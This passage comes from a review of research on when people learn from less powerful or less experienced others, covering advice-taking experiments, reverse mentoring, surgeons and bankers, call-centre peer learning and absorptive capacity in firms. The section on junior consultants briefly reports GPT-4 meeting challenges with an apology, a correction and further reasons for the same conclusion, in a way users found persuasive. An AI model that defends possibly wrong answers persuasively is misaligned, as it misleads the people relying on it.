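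When See and colleagues adjusted statistically for confidence, the link between power and advice-taking weakened in all four studies, and in three it was no longer significant. They found no sign that mood or a failure to consider other people's viewpoints explained the link. But they did not manipulate confidence, so feeling powerful could have raised confidence and reduced advice-taking independently.

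Only Study 4 could show whether ignoring advice made people less accurate, since in Studies 2 and 3 following correct advice was bound to help. The high-power group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average and the low-power group's by $8,748, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.086). The evidence that the high-power group made worse use of the advice is stronger. If participants had always averaged their own estimate with the adviser's, the average error would have been $8,473 in the high-power group and $8,250 in the low-power group. The high-power group's actual error was $1,542 larger than this, compared with only $498 for the low-power group (p = 0.013).

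Averaging is a fair benchmark here because the advisers were fellow students. With much weaker advisers, the high-power group's reluctance might have cost nothing.

### Experts, average advisers and competition

*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) examines whether power also makes people disregard expertise. In the first experiment, 107 students guessed the weight of people in photographs, did a similar writing exercise, and then guessed again with advice. The high-power group ignored the advice completely on 65.6% of judgements, compared with 34.2% in the control group and 25.7% in the low-power group.

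The next two experiments varied what participants heard about the adviser. In Experiment 2, with 132 students and jars of coins, some advisers had supposedly done ten practice rounds with feedback and others had not. In Experiment 3, with 199 students and the photographs again, the adviser had supposedly ranked either in the top 5% of an earlier group or in the middle of it. Participants ignored the advice completely on these shares of their judgements:

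| | Less expert adviser | More expert adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, low power | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| Experiment 2, high power | 67.7% | 75.5% |
| Experiment 3, low power | 31.0% | 6.7% |
| Experiment 3, high power | 53.3% | 56.0% |

The low-power groups paid more attention to experts than to non-experts, while the high-power groups did not distinguish significantly between them. Tost and colleagues conclude that people with neutral power also favour experts, but their evidence is weak. Experiment 2 had no neutral group, and in Experiment 3 the neutral group's preference for experts could have been chance (p = 0.10). Earlier research supports the conclusion better, since it often found that people give more weight to more capable advisers.

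All participants in Experiment 3 correctly remembered how good their adviser was, so the high-power group knew about the adviser's expertise but failed to use it.

Tost and colleagues propose that powerful people see experts as a threat to their standing, so they compete over who is right, become more confident and dismiss the advice. In Experiment 3, participants with expert advisers rated their competitiveness at 5.70 out of 7 in the high-power group and 4.32 in the low-power group. With average advisers, the ratings were 5.04 and 4.82, a difference that could be chance. Competitiveness may therefore help explain why powerful participants didn't listen to experts more than to average advisers, but it can't explain why they ignored average advisers so often. The researchers also measured competitiveness after participants had given their final answers, so it may be a result of dismissing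 an expert rather than a cause.

Experiment 4 tested the explanation more directly. All 202 participants wrote about having power, then learned they would later either cooperate or compete with their adviser. Those expecting to compete ignored experts on 38.7% of judgements and average advisers on 37.0%. Those expecting to cooperate ignored experts on only 15.1%, but average advisers on 36%. They also felt less confident when the adviser was an expert.

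The prospect of cooperation made powerful people more open to expert advisers but not to average ones. The experiment had no low-power group, so cooperation might have the same effect on anyone. It also had no group that received advice without expecting a later task, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from cooperation increasing openness and how much from competition reducing it.

These experiments also don't test whether powerful people give too little weight to advice from people less able than themselves. The "novice" in Experiments 3 and 4 was about as good as a typical participant, and the expert was much better, so the experiments test only whether powerful people miss good advice from people at least as able as themselves.

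### Have the power experiments replicated?

The experiments by See and colleagues and by Tost and colleagues do not seem to have been directly replicated, and attempts to replicate related findings have failed. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers an influential study that found powerful people less likely to take another person's perspective. The one replication it lists, part of a large project called Many Labs 3, found no evidence of the effect. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction* lists a failed attempt to replicate a study of power and ambivalence. Neither study was about advice, and a single failure doesn't prove an effect false, but these results are a reason for caution about the advice experiments.

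The writing exercise may also be weak. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019) found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where researchers recruit paid participants, widely disliked exercises of this kind. Recalling a powerful experience didn't improve their mood as expected, and it was less effective than an alternative method at creating a sense of power. Both advice papers checked their manipulations by asking participants how powerful they had felt in the event they described. High ratings show that people wrote the right kind of story, but they may not have still felt powerful when they were weighing the advice.

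A further concern about Tost and colleagues' paper is that Harvard revoked the tenure of one of its authors, Francesca Gino, after an investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies, as GBH News reported in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any misconduct, and Harvard has made no public finding about this paper. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators recorded where the data in their joint papers came from, the entry for this paper links her to the data for all four experiments. The site's organisers have not vetted the collaborators' answers.

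The two papers also differ greatly on the size of the effect. Both had people estimate the value of coins in jars and write about power. The difference in weight of advice between the low- and high-power groups was 0.09 in See and colleagues' Study 3 and 0.49 in Tost and colleagues' Experiment 2. The participants and payments differed, but nobody has established why the results were so far apart. In See and colleagues' first two studies, which didn't use the writing exercise, people who reported more power took less advice, but these studies don't establish that power was the cause. The evidence makes it plausible that people take somewhat less advice when they feel powerful. The very large effects need replication before anyone relies on them.

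### Giving a weaker partner too much say

People who decide together can make the opposite mistake. In *Equality Bias Impairs Collective Decision-Making Across Cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) studied pairs in Denmark, Iran and China. Each person looked for a faint target in brief displays, then gave an answer and a confidence rating. When the two disagreed, one of them decided for the pair. The researchers used these decisions to estimate how much weight each person gave the partner's opinion, and compared it with the weight that would have made the pair most accurate.

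Partners gave each other's opinions nearly as much weight as their own, however much their abilities differed. The more able partner therefore relied too much on the other's opinion, and the less able partner relied on it too little. The bias remained when pairs received explicit feedback about the gap in their abilities, and when they earned money for accurate joint decisions. The bias does the most harm in very unequal pairs, such as those below the 41% threshold for sharing confidence.

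People adjust too little for how good the other person is both here and in egocentric discounting, though the two results look like opposites. A judge starts by giving a stranger's estimate little weight, while two people with joint responsibility start by weighting their opinions almost equally. Politeness and the wish to share blame for a wrong answer may contribute to this, but these experiments didn't separate the possible reasons. Whether a stronger party listens too little or too much may depend heavily on whether it is deciding alone.

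### Useful knowledge that nobody mentions

In the experiments so far, participants could always see the other person's answer, but in a group discussion, a member's most useful knowledge may never come up. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The experimenter divides the facts among the group's members so that each member's share favors the wrong choice, while all the facts together favor the right one.

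Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. Ann has three strengths and Ben has two, all equally important. Everyone knows both of Ben's strengths, but each person knows only one of Ann's, and a different one:

| | Ann's strengths known | Ben's strengths known | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1 | 2 | Ben |
| Second member | 1 | 2 | Ben |
| Third member | 1 | 2 | Ben |
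| Whole group | 3 | 2 | Ann |

If the members voted before the discussion, they would all choose Ben, so they may see little to discuss. If they do talk, the facts they share are more likely to come up. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. All three members know each of Ben's strengths, so each strength has a 78% chance of coming up at least once. Each of Ann's strengths has only a 40% chance because only one member knows it, and all three of hers come up in only about 6% of discussions.

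*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 studies. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. The hidden-profile groups also mentioned far more of the facts they shared than of the facts only one member knew, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the unshared facts, and this mattered more than how much of the discussion they spent on those facts. Whether groups talked face to face or through a computer made no clear difference.

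The experimenters had given these groups all the complementary knowledge they needed, but members could not recognize a fact that its owner kept quiet. Even when a fact did come up, only one person could vouch for it, and it contradicted a preference the others already had.

The eightfold figure applies to a situation designed to mislead. In ordinary groups, the information everyone shares will often point to the right answer and a member's private information will confirm it. The experiments show how badly discussion can fail when one person's private knowledge should change the decision, but they don't measure how often such situations arise. Researchers have since given similar tasks to language models.

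### When the more able child gets worse

Advice experiments usually end with the revised answer, so they can't show whether anyone learned anything. Jonathan Tudge (1992), in *Processes and Consequences of Peer Collaboration*, tested children again after they had worked together. The 153 children, aged five to nine, predicted which way a balance beam would tip with weights at various distances from its centre. Tudge first worked out which rule each child used. Some looked only at the weights, for example, while others also took some account of distance.

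The children then worked alone or with a partner whose rule was equally good, better or worse. Pairs had to agree on each prediction, but they never saw whether they were right. In later tests taken alone, some children had improved and others had got worse. A more able child could end up using a worse rule than before, and the decline tended to last. The partner's mistakes had changed how such a child reasoned alone, so the child had not simply gone along with the partner to reach agreement.

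A child with a worse rule for predicting which way a balance beam will tip might still win an argument with a more able partner. A child who looks only at the weights always has a definite answer, while one who knows that distance also matters may have to guess when the heavier weight is closer to the centre. If neither sees the beam move, the less able child can sound more certain, and the more able child can't check who is right.

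In *The Cognitive Consequences of Collaborative Problem Solving With and Without Feedback* (Tudge, Winterhoff and Hogan, 1996), children who saw what the beam did after their predictions improved more than children who got no feedback. Seeing the beam tip the wrong way showed them that a particular prediction was false, so they could reject the rule behind it, whoever had suggested it. The feedback that failed to eliminate the equality bias showed people that their partner was usually worse, which didn't help them with the question at hand. Part of the children's gain, though, probably came from seeing the beam and would have been possible without a partner.

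### What short tasks between strangers can show

Short experiments let researchers decide at random who feels powerful or who hears that an adviser is an expert. Researchers also know the right answer, so they can tell whether giving advice more weight would have helped. Both are usually hard to do in an office, where a manager who ignores junior staff may be arrogant or may have learned from experience that their suggestions are poor.

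When an experiment shows a judge only a stranger's numerical estimate, the judge lacks most of the usual ways to recognise good advice. The judge can't ask for reasons or check a fact, and often doesn't know how the adviser did before. Someone who gives advice little weight in these conditions might treat a trainee very differently if the trainee could point to the line in a patient's chart that everyone else missed. The experiments may also make listening look easier than it is. Ignoring the adviser has no social consequences, and the adviser always gives an opinion, whereas a junior employee may decide that it is safer to keep quiet.

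Power in the laboratory also differs from a position someone has held for years. Tost and colleagues point out that people in authority may get used to it and stop feeling especially powerful, and that those secure in their position may find experts less threatening. Their participants also hadn't asked for the advice. The researchers suspect that asking for it would confirm a powerful person's standing and so remove the threat. If so, their results would apply poorly to a manager who has chosen to learn from a junior colleague.

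Of these studies, only See and colleagues' survey looked at behaviour in real jobs, and it measured how people treated their peers. A closer test would need three things that none of these experiments combined: a senior person with an established position, a junior with a known and weaker record, and advice worth taking only some of the time.

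## Field studies of senior staff who learn from juniors

Few real workplace tasks have a known right answer, so field researchers can often describe how a senior person treated a junior's knowledge but cannot measure how much the senior person learned.

### Reverse mentoring programmes

Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, usually gets the credit for inventing reverse mentoring. Mind Tools' *Reverse Mentoring* reports that in the late 1990s Welch came to believe the company's youngest recruits knew far more about new technology than their managers did. He asked 500 top executives to find mentors among these recruits.

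Much of the field evidence has this shape: a senior person who does the whole job better lacks one ingredient that a junior has.

It is hard to find evaluations that test what executives can do before and after a programme like this and compare them with executives who took an ordinary course. Most reports rely on participants' own accounts, which are weak evidence of learning. Executives who enjoyed the meetings will tend to call them useful, and junior mentors have little reason to say that a director learned nothing.

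Academic studies have often looked at factors that probably affect how much senior staff learn from juniors, rather than measuring that learning. Saksida, Mihelič and Kaše (2018), in *Skill Development in Reverse Mentoring*, examined what motivates mentors and learners. *Self‐Other Stances in Reverse Mentoring for Workplace Inclusion* (2026) explores how junior mentors from minority groups and senior mentees from privileged ones relate to each other.

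*Reverse mentoring can be a win-win relationship in the multi-generational workplace* (Browne and Gannon, 2021) reports that relationships begun to fill a gap in the senior person's knowledge tended to end within a few months, when the junior had no more to teach. Senior people who chose a personal, often private goal were the most likely to work at overcoming the imbalance of power, and they gained more. The early endings weren't necessarily failures. If an executive needs to learn one piece of software and a recruit teaches it in ten weeks, they have no reason to continue.

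Status can also keep senior staff from learning while the junior still has plenty to teach. Katherine Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management and three colleagues spent nearly two years observing employees as their organisation introduced new technology. MIT Sloan reports that friction often arose between juniors who were comfortable with the technology and their more senior coworkers, because the change upset the usual hierarchy. Sara Singer, one of the researchers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that status barriers like these can keep medical professionals from learning new skills.

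### Surgeons and bankers

Some senior professionals learn a new technology from their juniors during ordinary work, without a formal programme. Roberto (2024), in *Should Senior Managers Learn about AI*, describes a study by the ethnographer Stephen Barley in which senior radiologists learned about CT scanning from less experienced colleagues.

*Inverted Apprenticeship* (Beane and Anthony, 2024) examines how senior staff learn about new technology from juniors in two very different professions, urological surgery and investment banking. The surgery research focused on a surgical robot and drew on two studies covering 18 hospitals and 94 procedures. The banking research focused on analytical software and drew on 18 months of fieldwork, including daily involvement in a department's activities. Beane's university, UCSB, summarizes the findings in *Inverted apprenticeships*.

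*Inverted Apprenticeship* describes a dilemma that senior people in both professions faced. Others assume that senior people are experts, so a surgeon who signs up for a beginners' course risks looking less expert. Senior people also have little time to train, because they spend their days on complex cases, using the old methods. They are responsible for teaching juniors, and they are past the career stage at which people normally train. In an inverted apprenticeship, the senior person gets around these obstacles by changing how they work with juniors, so that they can learn the new skill on the job while keeping their position.

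Beane and Anthony found four ways in which senior people did this, two of them much more common than the rest. They call the first stalling. Some surgeons who were already skilled at the older methods, and earned well from them, slowed the adoption of the robot, often by suppressing training or by agreeing to the change only at the last minute. They understood the robot only superficially and lacked the skill to use it. In time, stalling also damaged their credibility, made it harder to hire talented people and limited what they could offer patients.

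The other common pathway, leveraging, occurred in banking. The software that junior bankers used was peripheral to the senior bankers' work. The seniors acted as if very little had changed and used their status to get juniors to teach them about it discreetly. This gave them the information they needed and left the hierarchy intact, but the seniors too gained only a superficial understanding. The teaching also took up the juniors' time.

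In confronting, surgeons who thought the robot was worse than the older methods, or only slightly better, avoided using it. They learned just enough from juniors to criticise it, which left their knowledge shallow and biased against the robot, and they pointed to their good results with the older methods as proof that they didn't need to change. Their juniors wanted to learn the new system but feared their seniors' disapproval, and often became proficient in neither the new method nor the old.

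Only seeking, which was rare but occurred in both professions, gave senior people a deep understanding of the technology. Seniors who did this arranged to explore it with juniors while doing real work. The juniors benefited too, because the seniors could draw on long experience to write templates and annotated guides that made the technology easier to use.

In all four cases the juniors had complementary knowledge, and in leveraging, the seniors clearly recognised its value. Seeking differed in how the seniors used that knowledge. A senior banker can learn what a piece of software does from a ten-minute explanation, but will probably need to work with it to notice when a junior has used it wrongly. Beane makes a similar distinction in McKinsey's *Author Talks*, defining skill as the ability to produce results reliably under pressure, which takes practice in real conditions.

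Leveraging may still be sensible for a senior banker who will never need to use the software, since the banker's time is expensive and an explanation takes little of it. But a senior who depends on juniors for explanations has few ways to tell a good one from a bad one.

Few people chose seeking, and Beane and Anthony attribute this to seniors' beliefs about status, not to their experience or skill with technology. Seekers believed that technical expertise would raise their standing among their peers. Some thought it would set them apart from other senior people, and some thought it would help them keep their authority when juniors' work was inconsistent. They were therefore willing to look less expert in front of colleagues for a while. This fits the suggestion from the power experiments that people dismiss expertise when it seems to threaten their position.

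The evidence for this explanation comes from comparing cases, because researchers can't randomly assign beliefs to surgeons. The beliefs may also have been accurate. If a hospital's leading surgeons all admire skill with the robot, learning it raises a surgeon's standing, and the hospital is then as much a cause of seeking help from juniors as the surgeon's attitude is. UCSB's advice to employers rests on the same assumption. It recommends that they commit firmly to a new technology or firmly reject it, celebrate senior people who learn, and change performance measures to match. This advice follows from the four pathways, but this kind of fieldwork doesn't test whether it works.

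All four pathways let senior people keep or improve their position, at least for a time, although what they learned varied widely, so a surgeon can learn almost nothing from juniors and feel little immediate pressure to do better. Beane said in *Matt Beane on the 3 Cs of skill development* (2025) that this kind of learning does not often go well. When it does, the senior person gives the junior access to more complex work in return for help with the technology, but when it goes badly, the junior does the teaching and gets little back.

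The technology can also make the two sides less likely to work together. In traditional surgery, as Beane describes it, the surgeon and trainee work side by side, both with their hands inside the patient. With a surgical robot, one person at a console can carry out the whole procedure, so the surgeon never has to hand over the controls. As a result, the trainee gets less practice, and the surgeon spends less time with someone who might have taught them the next new technology.

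### When the junior is a beginner too

Most of the surgeons and bankers learned too little from juniors who knew the technology better. With generative AI, senior people may instead rely too much on juniors, because a junior who seems fluent may have started using it only recently. Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf of Warwick Business School and six co-authors argue this in a 2024 working paper, *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*.

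MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* describes interviews conducted in July and August 2023 with 78 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants, who had one or two years' experience, had just used OpenAI's GPT-4 to advise a fictional clothing company on how to increase its revenue and profit, using financial data and interviews with company insiders. The researchers asked them whether their use of AI might cause problems with their managers, and how to deal with those problems.

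The juniors expected managers to worry about four things: wrong answers, answers that nobody could explain, answers that didn't fit the situation, and people relying on AI without thinking. They considered these risks more manageable than they thought their managers would. Kellogg and Lifshitz-Assaf compared the juniors' remedies with those of AI experts in an interview for SHRM's *Why Younger Workers Teaching Generative AI Can Be Risky*:

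| Managers' expected worry | What juniors suggested | What experts recommended at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Have managers review prompts and responses | Set up a monitoring system; use a model that links to its sources |
| Answers nobody can explain | Explain the model's logic to managers and agree on a process | Don't use the model where an explanation is essential |
| Answers that don't fit the situation | Use AI only where context doesn't matter | Supply the model with the relevant documents |
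| Unthinking reliance on AI | Train users to take ownership of their work | Design an interface that shows how uncertain an answer is |

The juniors trusted the model too much on explanations and underestimated it on context. Most of their other remedies depended on project members being careful, which the experts considered unrealistic. Kellogg pointed out that managers would never have time to review every prompt and response. The Decoder's *Study shows junior staff are not necessarily good AI teachers* notes that the juniors seemed to have a basic grasp of the pitfalls and that their suggestions weren't necessarily wrong. A manager who followed them would probably have been somewhat safer than one who did nothing.

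The interview question may have encouraged the answers that the researchers criticise. Someone asked about problems with their manager will naturally suggest ways of working with the manager. The consultants might have said more about the software's design if the researchers had asked how the company should introduce it. Junior consultants also had little reason to think about which systems the company buys, because they have no say in the choice.

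The consultants' experience with GPT-4 also shows how a junior can pass on an error in a form that is hard to spot. Lifshitz-Assaf said the model improved the consultants' writing whether their recommendation was right or wrong. A manager who takes a clear, persuasive report as a sign of careful work would therefore be easier to mislead. Some consultants challenged the model, for example by asking whether the company's staff had really made the comments in its answer. The reply would contain an apology, a correction and five more reasons for the same conclusion. Kellogg said the juniors found this persuasive.

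MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024) reports that in earlier research, the main obstacle to juniors teaching seniors was that seniors felt it threatened their status. Kellogg and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the quality of the advice, but they studied only the advice and didn't observe managers hearing, following or learning from it. Lifshitz-Assaf may well be right that leaders are "over-trusting the juniors", but interviews with juniors can't measure how much their managers trust them. The advice was also judged against expert opinion about a 2023 model, and the junior consultants had little previous experience with the technology. A junior who has used AI every day for two years could be a much better teacher.

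Kellogg still thinks organisations should let people learn from juniors, who are close to the work and willing to experiment, as long as this isn't their only strategy. Both researchers recommend structured experiments in which many teams try different uses of AI and a central group tracks which ones work. They also recommend that companies test the model's reliability on each part of a task separately. Managers could then see whether an idea works instead of judging it by who suggested it. Kellogg wants the central group to include every kind of job that the technology affects. In other settings, she has found that administrative staff may know something important but won't mention it unless they have a seat on such a group.

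Beane heard about another arrangement in interviews about AI at more than 80 organisations that develop software. Some senior engineers give four or five juniors a few hours to do a task that would normally take weeks, and expect them to use AI as heavily as they can. Everyone knows the code will have subtle faults. The senior engineer looks for these and has the juniors work out how to fix them. By Beane's rough account, about 80% of the code is usable. The senior engineer doesn't have to trust the juniors' judgement, but must be skilled enough to find the faults. These are the companies' own descriptions, and Beane had not yet published the study when he described it.

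### What strong performers gain from weaker colleagues

New technology is a favourable case for learning from juniors, since they often have a head start with it. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when strong and weak performers do the same job, through an experiment at an American call centre whose agents sold television, phone and internet services. The phone system assigned callers to agents at random, so revenue per call was a reasonable measure of selling ability. An agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more per call than one at the 25th.

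The researchers divided 653 agents into four groups, according to who managed them, and gave each agent a randomly chosen partner. For four weeks, the first group had structured meetings. Partners filled in worksheets about their own strengths and difficulties, asked each other for advice, wrote it down and met again over a free lunch. In the second group, pairs could win weekly prizes worth about $50 for increasing their joint sales. The third group had both meetings and prizes, and the fourth had neither.

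During those four weeks, revenue per call rose by 24% in the group with meetings alone and by 13% in the group with prizes alone. The effect of the prizes disappeared as soon as they stopped. Agents who had held meetings were still selling about a fifth more 20 weeks later, which suggests that they had learned something and weren't just trying harder. The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* reports a more cautious figure of over 15% for the gain from meetings.

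Sandvik and colleagues then separated agents who had been above the median before the experiment from those who had been below it. In the groups with meetings, the high performers had started at an average of $69.74 per call and the low performers at $43.31. These are the estimated changes in revenue per call in the 20 weeks after the meetings ended:

| | With a high-performing partner | With a low-performing partner |
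|---|---|---|
| Low performers | +$21.55 | +$7.89 |
| High performers | +$7.69 | −$1.18 |

Low performers gained most from a strong partner, and high performers gained from each other. High performers with a weak partner showed no detectable gain, but no real harm either. Their sales held steady, and they answered as many calls as before.

According to the worksheets, 74% of the low performers passed on at least one piece of practical knowledge, compared with 93% of the high performers. Typical tips were to quote the full price before mentioning a special offer, or to hold back discounts until the caller had explained what they needed. A strong seller may have already known this or may have ignored it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Some weaker partners may also have had no criticism to offer. One agent wrote that their partner, who was new, had told them they "got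 it down".

Reluctance to ask is probably only part of the explanation. It did hold back the weaker agents. Almost all of those surveyed could name three of the best sellers in their division, but one said she would never have had the courage to approach her partner without the meetings. The worksheets told both strong and weak agents to ask for advice, so a strong agent could consult a weak one without embarrassment. The company later used the meetings as the model for a traditional mentoring scheme, in which experienced agents helped new recruits.

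Wage records show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In *Learning from Coworkers*, Jarosch, Oberfield and Rossi-Hansberg (2021) used German data from 1999 to 2009 covering every employee at a sample of workplaces. They compared workers with the same current wage who were alike in age, education, occupation and time in the job. Three years later, a worker's wage was about 1.5% higher if their better-paid colleagues had earned 10% more on average, but only about 0.4% higher if their worse-paid colleagues had. Over periods of one to ten years, the increase linked to better-paid colleagues was three to five times the increase linked to worse-paid ones.

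The balance shifts with age and time in the job. The figures below are roughly the percentage by which a worker's wage is higher after three years for each 1% of extra pay among colleagues in the same workplace and occupation:

| | Better-paid colleagues | Worse-paid colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Youngest tenth | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Oldest tenth | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Shortest time in the job (tenth) | 0.26 | 0.01 |
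| Longest time in the job (tenth) | 0.01 | 0.06 |

For the oldest and longest-serving workers, only the pay of worse-paid colleagues still made a noticeable difference. This could be a sign that senior people learn from juniors, but the evidence is thin. A worse-paid colleague isn't always younger or less skilled, and wages can rise for reasons unrelated to learning. If people had learned useful general skills from worse-paid colleagues, they should have kept the benefit after moving to a new employer. Among all workers who changed employers, the link with worse-paid colleagues was close to zero after three years, while the link with better-paid colleagues had not weakened. There was a small positive link among those who had been out of work between jobs. But people who change jobs tend to be young, so these results are weak evidence about the oldest workers.

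Jarosch and colleagues found that the pay of worse-paid colleagues had no detectable effect on workers in the same occupation. It did affect workers in other occupations at the same workplace, about half as much as the pay of better-paid colleagues did. The researchers suggest that people can learn from almost anyone in a field they don't know well. This could also explain why strong sellers gained nothing measurable from weaker agents who did the same job with the same training, while experienced surgeons had a lot to learn from juniors who already knew the robot.

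## Studies of absorptive capacity in firms

Cohen and Levinthal hold that firms learn most easily about subjects they already know. This conflicts with the idea that people can learn from almost anyone in a field they don't know well.

Firms are harder to rank than analysts or call-centre agents. A chemical company and a university laboratory have no common task at which one outperforms the other, so most research on absorptive capacity is about learning from sources that are different rather than weaker.

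### Why it takes knowledge to gain knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal start from the idea from psychology that people remember new facts by linking them to what they already know. In one experiment they cite, students who had learned Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they already understood the concepts behind it.

In a firm, the person who hears about an idea is often not the person who could use it. Some firms rely on a few "gatekeepers" who follow outside developments and translate them for everyone else. This doesn't help if colleagues lack the background to understand the translation. Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing many people to outside developments, rather than just a few gatekeepers, when a field is changing fast and nobody can predict which department will need new information.

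They also think that colleagues' knowledge should overlap only partly. People need enough in common to understand each other, but a group whose members all share one specialism and its jargon may struggle to take in anything from outside. A similar trade-off applies between a firm and an outside source. Suppose a laboratory knows 100 things about a process and the firm already knows a share $x$ of them. If the firm's chance of understanding each of the others is also $x$, it can expect to learn $100x(1-x)$ new things. That is 9 if the overlap is 10%, 25 if it is 50%, and 9 if it is 90%. The exact peak depends on this made-up rule, but the firm learns nothing if it already knows none or all of what the laboratory knows.

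If learning requires related knowledge, a firm's own research has two uses: it produces discoveries, and it helps the firm understand other people's. In simplified form, Cohen and Levinthal's model of a firm's technical knowledge is

$$K = R + \gamma(R)\,(\theta S + T)$$

Here $R$ is the knowledge the firm's own research produces, $S$ is the knowledge its competitors' research produces, $\theta$ is the share of $S$ that leaks out, and $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. Absorptive capacity, $\gamma$, is the fraction of this knowledge from outside the firm that the firm can use, and it grows with the firm's own research.

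Suppose the outside knowledge is worth $20 million and the firm can use 20% of it. If research that yields $1 million of new knowledge also raises the usable share to 25%, the firm gains another $1 million from outside knowledge. This extra return is largest when outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to use without expertise. If anyone could learn it from a manual, more research wouldn't raise the share the firm can use.

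### Testing the theory on research budgets

Cohen and Levinthal couldn't observe absorptive capacity directly, so they tested whether firms spend on research as the theory predicts. Their data covered research spending from 1975 to 1977 for 1,719 business units from 318 firms in 151 lines of business. They combined this with a survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven scientific fields were to technical progress in their industry.

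The researchers assumed that firms find it harder to use findings from basic sciences such as physics than from applied sciences such as metallurgy, because basic scientists don't tailor their work to industry's needs. They therefore predicted that relevant basic science would prompt firms to do more research of their own. The data fitted this prediction. Research spending was higher by about 0.19% of sales for each extra point of relevance in a basic science, and lower by about 0.08% of sales for each extra point in an applied science. The link between a source's importance and research spending was also stronger for universities than for government laboratories, and weakest for equipment suppliers, whose knowledge is closest to ready for use. Chance could explain some of these differences between sources.

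Cohen and Levinthal found that firms in chemicals and electrical equipment spent more on research where more knowledge leaked to competitors, although the result fell just short of significance under one of their statistical methods. Economists had usually assumed that leaks discourage research, because competitors benefit for free. The finding makes sense if firms do research partly to exploit their competitors' leaks.

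This evidence is indirect. Industries close to basic science may spend more on research simply because it is more profitable there, and spending doesn't show that a firm learned anything. The study also provides little evidence about learning from weaker teachers, because a university chemist might be unable to run a chemical plant but is an expert on what the firm wants to know.

### Learning from a particular partner

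Lane and Lubatkin (1998), in *Relative Absorptive-Capacity and Interorganizational Learning*, defined absorptive capacity for a pair of firms, a student and a teacher, rather than for one firm alone. On this view, how well a firm learns depends on which organisation it learns from, so a drug company might learn a lot from one laboratory and almost nothing from another that is just as good.

Lane and Lubatkin tested this on research alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009) summarise the results in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*. Firms reported learning more when they and their partners had similar basic scientific knowledge, and how the firms were organised also mattered. Two firms with the same grounding in biology can understand each other and still have different specialisms to share.

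Many biotechnology companies were new and had little experience of bringing a drug to market. Genentech, for example, licensed its human insulin to the much larger Eli Lilly instead of selling it alone. In such alliances, the biotechnology company that did the teaching was often weaker in the drug business as a whole but stronger in the new biology, much as the junior bankers knew more about software.

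Lane, Salk and Lyles (2001) later measured the stages of learning separately. Volberda and colleagues report that, in this study, recognising and assimilating outside knowledge affected how much of it a firm acquired, while using that knowledge was directly linked to the firm's performance.

How much a firm learns from a partner also changes over time. Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012), in *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, tracked alliances through the partners' citations of each other's patents. Learning rose at first and later fell, and different conditions helped at different stages:

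| | Early in the alliance | Later in the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Similar technology | Slightly more learning | Much more learning, at moderate similarity |
| Wide range of technologies | More learning | Effect fades |
| High research spending | Less learning | Considerably more learning |

Schildt and colleagues suggest that firms are limited at first by how much they can absorb, and later by how much they can use. To their surprise, firms that spent heavily on research learned less early on. Such firms may be busy with their own projects or may overrate their own ideas, but citations can't show which explanation is right. It is also unclear why learning later declined. Partners may have run out of things to teach, like the junior mentors whose meetings ended after a few months, or they may have lost interest.

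Patents are a rough measure of learning. Firms don't patent everything they learn, and patent examiners add some citations to work that the inventors may never have read. Other researchers have used patents to measure absorptive capacity itself. Volberda and colleagues mention a study that measured drug companies' absorptive capacity by their patents, new products and reputation. Finding that firms with high absorptive capacity innovate more would then be close to circular, because the firms got their high scores by innovating.

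The popularity of absorptive capacity has done little to clarify the concept. *Absorptive Capacity: A Process Perspective* (Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues, 2008) cites a review of 289 articles that mention it. Only 64 discussed it fully, and only four seriously tried to extend it.

### Why good practices don't spread inside firms

Large companies often find that one unit is twice as productive as another at the same activity, yet the better method doesn't spread. Managers tend to blame motivation, saying that units are jealous of each other, guard their territory or reject anything "not invented here". Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, tested this explanation by surveying participants in 122 transfers of 38 practices at eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The 271 completed questionnaires came from the units that supplied the practices,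 the units that received them and third parties.

Szulanski measured how much trouble each transfer had caused, from before the decision to go ahead until the practice became routine, and estimated how strongly various obstacles contributed. A larger weight means a larger contribution:

| Obstacle | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| People don't fully understand why the practice works | 0.34 |
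| Source and recipient have a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Recipient doesn't see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |

Szulanski concludes that when units fail to learn, it may be more because they don't know how than because they don't want to. The main analysis used 87 of the 271 questionnaires, because many people had skipped questions. When he dropped the measure with the most missing answers, he could use 142. The three largest obstacles remained the largest, but the smaller weights were unstable.

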